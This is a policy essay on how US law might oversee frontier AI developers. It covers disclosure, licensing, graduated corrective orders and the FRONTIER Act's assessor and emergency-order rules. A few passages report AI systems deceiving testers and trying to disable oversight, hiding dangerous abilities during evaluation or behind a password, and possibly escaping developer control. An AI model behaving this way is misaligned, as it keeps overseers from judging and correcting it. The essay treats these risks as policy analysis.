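Developers have also asked for protection from the liability on which this argument relies. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models should receive "liability protections", including relief from state rules on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Supporters of deterrence would have to reject such a bargain, as Anthropic (2026) does in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which says that complying with a federal safety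 law should not give a company immunity under state law. The framework would also set civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue.

Courts are slow, and supporters expect damage to a developer's reputation to take effect sooner. A developer caught in a false claim may lose customers who rely on its safeguards, and investors may sell its shares, as they often do when a company restates its accounts. An insurer may charge more or refuse cover. Securities law adds to the pressure on companies with public shareholders, which Anthropic has had since November 2026.

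The best direct evidence about AI developers concerns recruitment. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the story plausible but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to please Anthropic. The story also shows companies copying good practice, not being punished for false claims. Anthropic's August 2024 letter called public disapproval a "very soft incentive" and recommended adding harder ones, such as stronger liability or the regulation of insurance.

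### Free speech and arbitrary orders

American courts are more suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance, known as prior restraints, than of penalties for what someone has already published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security. A developer could argue that releasing a model is also publication, since people write its code and it produces text.

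There is some precedent for acting afterwards instead of requiring approval first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a cryptographer to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did. An order to withdraw a model because it can break into computer networks would therefore have a better chance in court than one aimed at the opinions the model expresses.

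Free-speech law can also limit disclosure rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that X would probably succeed in challenging a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Judges are more willing to let a state make a company disclose plain facts, such as which tests it ran, than its opinion on a contested question. A statement that a model's risk is "low" is partly fact and partly opinion, so a developer might challenge a duty to publish one. The constitutional argument favours disclosure over bans, but less strongly than its supporters sometimes suppose.

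Officials with the power to stop models might also use it selectively. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two of its models. Under possible safeguards in Anthropic's framework, a regulator might have to ask a court for any remedy, act only on listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. For imminent dangers, it could impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it. These safeguards would address much of the worry about arbitrary orders but would slow the regulator somewhat.

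### Finding out that a claim is false

Corrections, fines and lost customers all depend on someone discovering that a claim is wrong. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans. Guha and colleagues found that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and that it is notoriously hard to ensure outside auditors are independent and accurate.

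AI models may add to the problem by deceiving their testers. The California report that introduced "trust but verify" also documents AI systems that strategically deceived people and tried to disable oversight, according to an analysis on Mondaq. If a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, its developer may publish a false claim reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 excuses such claims, so the state would have nobody to punish until the ability caused harm. In the case of the invalid safeguard test, the auditor could show only that the evidence did not support the claim.

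Defenders of disclosure can answer that officials need the same knowledge to approve a model in advance as to check claims about it afterwards. An expert who cannot spot a false claim after release is unlikely to spot it beforehand under deadline pressure. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that approval at the moment of release could easily be rushed. She would prefer regular checks, perhaps every quarter, on the most capable models inside each company. Wide use also exposes some faults that no test before release would find.

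The case for later correction is strongest for faults that cause small harms first, because the company can fix them before they do worse. It is weaker for a single catastrophic misuse. It also does not address the burden of proof. A developer that needs approval cannot release its model until it shows that its safeguards work, whereas under a system of correction the model stays on sale until someone proves that the safeguards fail. Lawmakers could narrow this gap without requiring approval by treating an unsupported safety claim as misleading in itself. The developer would then have to withdraw the claim but could keep selling the model.

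### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand in late 2026

Anthropic no longer thinks that disclosure and deterrence are enough. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei defended transparency as the right policy for 2023 and 2024, when the dangers were still vague, but said that "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wants outside testers to assess powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. His change of mind is consistent with the evidence dilemma, an argument about when to write strict rules. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

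Anthropic still wants to keep any government power to halt models narrow. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, in autumn 2026 the company circulated a draft federal bill that would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend a model. The department would have had to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Under the bill, no other federal agency could have halted a model on its own authority. In October, CNA reports, Anthropic told Newsom that officials should be able to seek court orders against models that pose a serious risk, two years after it had objected to a similar power in SB 1047. It opposed a compulsory "kill switch" for whole models and preferred narrower steps, such as cutting off one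 customer.

On November 30 Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would cover developers' internal work. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI has moved in the same direction but remains closer to the disclosure view. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether companies may release them (CSO Online, *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*, 2026). In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window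 is open. We need to act*, 2026). He also endorsed California's two auditor bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent organisation find a company's safety protocols rigorous enough, but has not endorsed the whole bill. That requirement goes beyond checking whether a published claim is true. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. Such a gate might require only that a model be tested before release, or that it pass the test.

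Critics suspect that companies endorse mild rules to head off stricter ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warned that a federal law limited to basic transparency could prevent states from demanding more. It compared this with facial recognition, where Washington State passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use. Anthropic's draft bill partly fits this warning. It would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it also contained a power to suspend models.

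Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. He said Anthropic would revise it so that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called this an improvement but still unacceptable, because Anthropic had said that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding state law and, in his view, the draft lacked one.

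## The case for power to stop or redirect a developer in advance

Supporters of ex ante powers want to move the burden of proof onto the developer, which would have to make its case in advance to an official who can refuse. They argue that fines and corrected reports cannot undo some harms, and that frontier models make such harms hard to foresee and contain.

### Licences for release and for training

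*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why frontier AI models are hard to regulate. A developer may not know everything its model can do, because users keep finding new abilities after release by prompting it differently, training it further or connecting it to other software. Attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards. A model can also spread so widely that its developer can't recall it. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

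They doubted that voluntary standards would be enough and described two stronger options. The first was a supervisory authority that could publicise violations, fine companies and, in extreme cases, shut them out of the market. Since the authority would mostly act after a company had broken the rules, they also considered a second option, licences.

A deployment licence would require a developer to show that it met safety standards before releasing a model widely. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require the developer to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each new training run. The case for licensing development as well is that thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally before launching them, and some models may never go on sale.

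Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. It is easier to argue now that the evidence points to large-scale harm, after this year's hacking incidents and Amodei's statement that the risks have arrived. It is still unclear whether other approaches are inadequate, because California's law and the European Commission's enforcement powers both took effect only this year.

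### What a developer would have to submit

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval process, modelled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft types. He imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. Developers would report how much computation they planned to use for a model, and normally only projects above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted, would continue through the process.

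The developer would then apply for permission to train. A board of independent machine learning experts and senior agency inspectors would review the application, which would describe the model's design, training data and planned uses, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also forecast the model's capabilities at set points during training, with margins of error. A developer that overestimated these capabilities would have to pay for unnecessarily strong precautions, and one that underestimated them would risk a pause.

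During training, the developer would test saved copies of the model against the forecast. If the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through, and the developer expected it to improve substantially, the board could halt the run. The agency could therefore redirect a company before there was a product to withdraw or a public claim to correct.

Meanwhile, the two sides would agree on what requirements the finished model had to meet and how the developer would prove it met them. Some aircraft rules are very exact, such as one requiring emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants similarly specific requirements for AI where possible, but expects some to remain abstract.

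After training, the developer would run the agreed tests and submit the results with an argument for each requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. The board could ask for more evidence. If the model still did not meet the requirements, the developer could change it or apply for a narrower use. Approval would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. Inspections and periodic tests would continue after release, and the agency could suspend or revoke the approval.

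Before anyone ran the invalid safeguard test, the board would see the plan to send only plainly worded requests. Salvador wants tests to draw out the worst behaviour that users could obtain, so a competent reviewer should reject that plan. Fixing it then might take the developer a few days. If nobody objected, the flawed test would help the model earn an official certificate, which customers might trust more than the developer's own report.

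### Why an auditor might need a veto behind it

Apollo Research argued in 2023 that there is little point in auditing unless a finding of dangerous capabilities can stop a deployment. It also wanted regulations to specify what actions should follow particular test results, so that the response would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

Apollo stands to gain from compulsory audits, but it listed ways they could do harm. Developers might use them to make a risky model look safe, neglect their own safety work or point to the auditor if sued. Apollo wanted regulators to choose the auditors, because developers would be tempted to pick cheap and lenient ones.

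Competition makes a veto more attractive. A developer that holds back a doubtful model may lose customers to a rival that does not. Salvador cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. If every large developer needed approval, none would lose ground to another by waiting for proper tests, although foreign companies outside the law could still gain. Disclosure rules give much less protection against this pressure. Under California's law, a developer can release a model that its own safety staff think is dangerous if its framework permits the release and its public statements are accurate.

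The history of drug approval shows how one sceptical official with the power to refuse can prevent harm. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the application for thalidomide, which researchers later found to cause birth defects. Most of the harm occurred abroad, though Salvador notes 17 affected births in the United States. Kelsey could refuse without proving that the drug was harmful, because its maker had to satisfy her that it was safe. The case is good support for placing the burden of proof on developers, but weaker evidence that officials could judge an AI model as well as a drug.

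### Government review in Congress

Some lawmakers want officials to do the checking themselves. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend on testing before deployment. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has since introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require the National Security Agency to review new versions of the most powerful models before release. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the agency would have full access to determine whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension.

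Gottheimer has said private audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that draws on reporting by the Washington Examiner. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need this continuing assessment.

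An NSA review has some advantages over this, because the agency knows about cyberattacks from classified work and does not depend on developers for fees. But its review would cover a few kinds of misuse and leave out, for example, the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. New Jersey 101.5's report on Gottheimer's bill mentions a review and a deadline but no power to forbid a release. Without that power, the bill would give officials early knowledge of a danger but leave them to act under some other law.

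### Approving a model without an agreed test

An approval system needs a standard, and there is no accepted test of whether a frontier model is safe. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found an "inapposite mapping" between AI and fields with "large samples and well-defined risks", as quoted by Salvador. Drug regulators can estimate the odds of a side effect from trials on thousands of patients and decades of earlier cases, whereas AI regulators have few past disasters to learn from and must assess models that behave differently from one version to the next.

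Carpenter and Ezell also warned that officials might set standards as if future harms could be no worse than past ones, and that companies might submit false results. But they saw benefits in requiring approval. Companies would test more, because a regulator usually demands more evidence before a launch than a company does. A company that will need approval for its next product also has reason to be honest about the present one. Salvador thinks this incentive would be strong in AI, where a new model soon overtakes the last.

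He nevertheless says that two of the hardest problems for his scheme would be writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets each one. He doubts that the list could succeed without much more research. This is a serious concession because the rest of the process depends on the list, and a certificate issued against a poor list could be worse than no certificate.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer a partial answer. They would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and have regulators and outside parties watch closely how companies comply. Detailed rules would follow as knowledge improved. They assume that officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That seems right for the safeguard test. Even without a standard test,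 an inspector can see that staff never tried to disguise a request. But broad principles cost more to enforce and leave companies less sure of what they must do, which would make arbitrary refusals harder to challenge.

Compulsory approval could also speed up the missing research, since developers would need better tests to get their models approved. Salvador relies on this incentive, but it takes time to work, and the first models reviewed would face the weakest tests.

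Apollo Research pointed out that current tests can at best show that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. If a tester gets a model to write a working attack, officials have solid grounds to stop the model, but they cannot conclude that a model is safe because every tester failed. Present methods therefore support a power to block models with a demonstrated danger better than they support certifying models as safe. Some supporters of approval would accept a lower standard, under which a developer must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and below a clearly unacceptable level.

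### Whether a gate protects incumbents

Established companies can hire lawyers and testers and wait for months more easily than new ones can. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that his company supported licensing, which made some people wonder whether licences would protect established companies from new competitors. OpenAI had abandoned that position by June 2026.

Salvador considers the burden on newcomers easy to solve, because only a few rich companies could afford to train models above his threshold, and the government could subsidise smaller applicants, as Anderljung and colleagues also proposed. But the protection for newcomers is weaker than he suggests, because a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated. He cites a projection that a model as capable as one at his threshold, which cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, would cost about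 $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If officials kept the threshold where it was, many dangerous models would fall below it, and small companies would cross it as chips became cheaper. If officials raised it, they would miss an even larger number of dangerous models.

Spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would keep small companies out of the strictest tier, but they too can miss a cheap model that is dangerous. Amuse on X raises another problem, a shortage of assessors. If only a handful of organisations could assess a developer, each refusal or long queue would in effect be a ban, and a company short of capital might not survive it. The Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there were enough assessors. These reports would reveal a shortage, but the Office would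 not be adding assessors by publishing them.

A government reviewer would need the same scarce people. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts, while only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government when Salvador wrote. He hopes that having few applications would keep staffing needs low. But each new version of a model might need its own review, and there could be many more versions than generations.

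### Models that stay inside the company

Gottheimer's bill would not cover models that developers use only internally, whereas the FRONTIER Act asks assessors to consider internal use. Anderljung and colleagues proposed development licences partly to cover such models. They noted that the United States already controls some dangerous research before there is any product; for instance, most people who hold certain deadly germs and toxins must register, assess security risks and submit to inspections.

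Salvador's scheme would require approval for training and again for internal use, with requirements suited to a model that only trusted employees could access. But he admits that the rule on internal use would be very hard to enforce. Large training runs are expensive and easy to spot, whereas a company could secretly copy a model's weights after an approved run and give them to its engineers. A developer could also train a model to seem less capable unless the user supplied a password, and show officials only the weaker behaviour.

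Officials would probably depend on employees to report such cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee ignored instructions and told them. Salvador would protect and perhaps pay such employees, and notes that the SEC awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but an employee has to know about the cheating and decide to report it, and a small team could keep it secret for a long time.

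### The cost of waiting

Delay can make people less safe as well as poorer. A company defending its network may need a new model to find flaws before attackers do, and an old model with weak safeguards may stay in use while its replacement waits for approval. Anderljung and colleagues warned that heavy rules could slow safety research itself. Salvador ranks the burden on American developers among the hardest problems, estimating that no lead in AI lasts more than a year. The 60-day maximum review under Gottheimer's bill could use up about a sixth of a year-long lead.

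Good planning could recover some of this time. Salvador proposes that officials and developers agree on the tests while the model is still in training, and that developers be allowed to submit results as they come in. It is less clear how much time a proper review needs. Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug in 1938, then extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide.

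A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if officials miss it. The testing plan that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would have let the developer go ahead, so an overworked office would not have stopped it. If the developer had to wait, an overworked office could delay a safe product for months. More staff would ease both problems, and Salvador suggests that developers could fund them through fees. Fees supplied slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. He cautions that fees might also make a regulator too friendly to the companies that pay them.

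## The case for graduated corrective powers

An approval system takes up officials' time with every new model, including those without faults. Supporters of graduated powers would let developers release models without general approval and have officials concentrate on the faults that auditors find. Officials would first ask the developer to correct a fault, then order the correction if the developer did too little, and could suspend the model if the danger became extreme. Bank supervision is the closest existing precedent.

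This approach suits the kind of evidence that audits of AI models tend to produce. The auditor who discovers the invalid safeguard test has found a reason for doubt, which is enough to justify a second test or a temporary filter, since both are inexpensive and easy to reverse. It is seldom enough to justify withdrawing a product from all its customers. Officials also learn from how the developer responds at each step. A developer that reruns the test within a week has probably made an honest mistake, while one that argues for two months may suspect that a proper test would show the safeguard doesn't work.

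The main weakness of graduated powers is that the model usually stays on sale while officials work through the steps. A developer could answer every letter on the last permitted day and change nothing. A graduated system therefore needs short deadlines and a power that officials can use when a developer has replied but has not fixed the fault.

### Who checks what under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American attempt at such a system is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which has three tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework,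 comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. These duties resemble those in the Illinois law.

Only the few developers above the bill's highest revenue and spending thresholds would also need an IVO, whereas hiring one is voluntary in California. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and run the system.

The IVO would have to answer a harder question than the annual auditor, namely whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a term it defines much as state law does. An IVO could therefore fault a developer that had followed its own framework perfectly.

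There is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a disaster, so two competent IVOs might reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A very useful model could also pass at a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail.

### From a finding to a reply

If the developer in the safeguard example were large enough to need an IVO, the IVO could see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine the company's systems, including models used only internally. The developer could impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any limits on its work.

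The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would list the invalid test as a deficiency and might recommend a new test by skilled attackers, with stricter filters until the results came in. The developer and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. The following deadlines would then apply.

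| Latest day | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | IVO | Send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | Developer | Tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections |
| 21 | IVO | Give the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | Developer | Send the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |

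The public might not learn exactly what was wrong, because a developer may redact details of its risk-prevention mechanisms, and those details would probably include a weakness in its safeguards. The Under Secretary can check whether a redaction goes too far.

The bill does not expressly require the developer to correct the model report containing the unsupported claim. It forbids knowingly false statements in these reports, but the staff in the example may have sincerely believed in their test. Customers would have to find the correction in the summary of the IVO's findings.

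The IVO's duties continue after day 30. It must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the Under Secretary is no longer accurate or is materially misleading. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The response and the opinion must both reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer's receiving the supplemental report. If the developer had promised a new test by October and then quietly dropped it, the IVO would have to report this once it found out.

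### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If an IVO determined that a client's model posed such a risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

Such an order could apply only to particular customers, uses or means of access, or only to a model that lacks a specified safeguard. In the example, the Secretary might bar unvetted customers from using the model for security work until its safeguards had passed a proper test. The order could cover training and internal use as well as sales. Unless it stated otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by making small changes and renaming the model.

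The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. It could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, though the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

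A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met or the danger has passed.

An overworked department could also lose its case by missing one of these deadlines. If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain before the provisional order lapsed. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

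Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a developer might lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge considered the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it. Anyone who broke an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could also face a criminal fine and up to ten years in prison.

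The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill explicitly applies the limit to the President and lets developers sue over any attempt to get around it. The government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June helps explain why a developer might want this protection. But the clause covers only actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could argue that export law still applied if they said they were keeping technology from a foreign rival.

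The clause would also interfere with a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If Congress passed both bills as written, the department probably could not enforce an order issued on the ground of imminent catastrophe, because the FRONTIER Act recognises other powers of this kind only if the law creating them expressly refers to its own section on emergency orders.

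### After the developer says no

Suppose that on day 14 the developer writes that it considers its test adequate and will revisit the matter next year. The IVO gives its opinion that this response is inadequate, and by day 30 the Under Secretary has the whole exchange.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no clear power to order a correction. A developer that failed to reply, refused the IVO access or misrepresented its actions could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the section on IVOs does not list failure to carry out a recommendation as a violation, so a developer that replied to the IVO's letter by refusing to follow the recommendation might face no penalty.

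The drafters foresaw that developers might refuse to correct faults. An IVO can lose its licence if the precautions for a model it verified prove inadequate, but it is protected if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The bill sets no equally clear penalty for the developer.

The most useful indirect way to force a correction is the Under Secretary's power to require an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce earlier findings or to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections. Since IVOs have access to the company's systems, the Under Secretary could probably have one run the adversarial test that the developer declined to run. This would show whether the safeguards worked, but the developer would not have to tighten its filters while waiting for the results.

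The developer must also comply with its own framework, and the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can ask a court for an injunction to enforce it. If the developer promised adversarial testing in its framework, a judge could order the company to do it. The Under Secretary will also set minimum requirements for frameworks and could make adversarial testing one of them, but a general rule helps only with faults that officials have thought of in advance.

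The bill also directs the Under Secretary to issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This phrase might support binding orders to developers, but it appears in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to corrections by the IVOs themselves. Elsewhere the bill mentions "corrective action obligations under this section", although the section sets out only duties to recommend, reply, report and reassess. A court would have to decide what the drafters meant, and a large company would have good reason to fight an order based on such uncertain wording.

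The emergency power might be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act on a present risk even if the disaster were years away. Judges might instead hold that "imminent" requires more, especially in a section about emergencies. On either reading, the Secretary would need evidence that the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and an invalid test is not such evidence.

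*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) explains why an auditor's lack of a veto matters. In financial markets, gatekeepers such as auditors can disrupt a client's misconduct by withholding their cooperation, especially if the law requires the client to have their certificate. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to have an IVO, but not to get a favourable report from it. An IVO could resign, leaving the developer in breach of the law until it found a replacement, but that threat is weak if another licensed firm wants the work.

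Langenbucher also notes that fees from one important client can outweigh a gatekeeper's concern for its reputation. This is a particular danger in a market with only a few very large developers. An IVO's main reason to be strict is the risk of losing its licence, because the bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophes unless it engaged in wilful misconduct.

### What critics want changed

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it. It asked Congress to give the government "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that officials could press companies to close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom did not specify the tools. It naturally wants IVOs to have influence, but the bill's text supports its complaint.

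The Canary Institute for AI Policy also likes much of the bill, and its founder, Daniel Parshall, praised the speed and quality of the sponsors' revisions in a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published. But the institute points out that the 72-hour referral, the only compulsory route to the emergency power, covers roughly five companies. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass the reports on, and the Secretary has no duty to act on any report. A dangerous model from the sixth-largest company could therefore go unchecked even if the company reported the warning signs on time.

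The institute also objects that the bill creates no investigators. Aviation has both a confidential system for reporting mistakes and the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a crash. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have no subpoena power to follow up an incident report. This criticism is fair for smaller developers but less so for the largest, because the Under Secretary could demand an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials and require a further assessment.

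The institute also worries that the Under Secretary would be a political appointee chosen by the Secretary without Senate confirmation, and that the bill provides no general budget for the office. The registration fees it charges developers would pay only for the registry. If nobody in the office had time to read the IVOs' reports, the short deadlines would achieve little. The bill would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, and the institute wants them to be able to do both.

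Both the institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticise the bill's treatment of whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the bill gives them no avenue to report violations. That is a little too strong, because any member of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially. But employees who did so would have no protection against dismissal. An engineer who knew that the safeguard test was worthless might therefore keep quiet, and the reporting system does not cover weak tests.

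Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would generally require a developer to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deploying a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill makes corrections binding by requiring a review of every covered model before deployment, which supporters of graduated powers hope to avoid.

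A smaller change to the FRONTIER Act might be enough. The Act could let the Under Secretary turn an IVO's recommendation into an order if the IVO found the developer's reply inadequate and the developer had been given a quick hearing. In the safeguard example, the Under Secretary could order the developer soon after day 30 to run a proper test and keep stricter filters in place until the test was finished. A public official would make the decision, and the model could stay on sale.

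### The defence of a high threshold

The sponsors present the bill's restraint as a strength. Obernolte said that Congress must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and his Republican colleague Scott Franklin praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These arguments better explain why the bill covers so few companies than why it lets those companies ignore their assessors.

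A better argument concerns the IVO's incentives. An IVO can protect its licence by showing that it warned of a fault and recommended a remedy, so it has reason to recommend every precaution it can think of. As long as its advice is not binding, the developer can adopt the useful suggestions and explain why it rejects the rest. If every recommendation were an order, the developer might spend its safety budget on precautions that mainly protect the IVO's licence. It would also have reason to contest every finding, and staff who now discuss problems frankly with the assessors might start to speak through lawyers.

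Officials can misuse small orders too. A government with a grudge against one developer might demand a new test every month, which would attract less attention than a shutdown. The export-control episode makes this a realistic concern. A high threshold at least forces the Secretary to make a serious public case.

Disclosure may also have some of the effect of an order, because customers, insurers and investors could ask why the developer had not acted on the published findings.

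These arguments justify the high threshold for suspending a model, since a mistaken suspension could cut off hospitals, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. They are less persuasive against a limited order to repeat one test. Congress could guard against excessive recommendations by having the Under Secretary decide which were necessary, and against harassment by requiring published reasons and allowing an appeal. Public pressure is also weakest in the example, because the developer could redact the details that would show customers how serious the flaw was.

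### The bill's status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the House might combine several AI bills into one package for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On December 2, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

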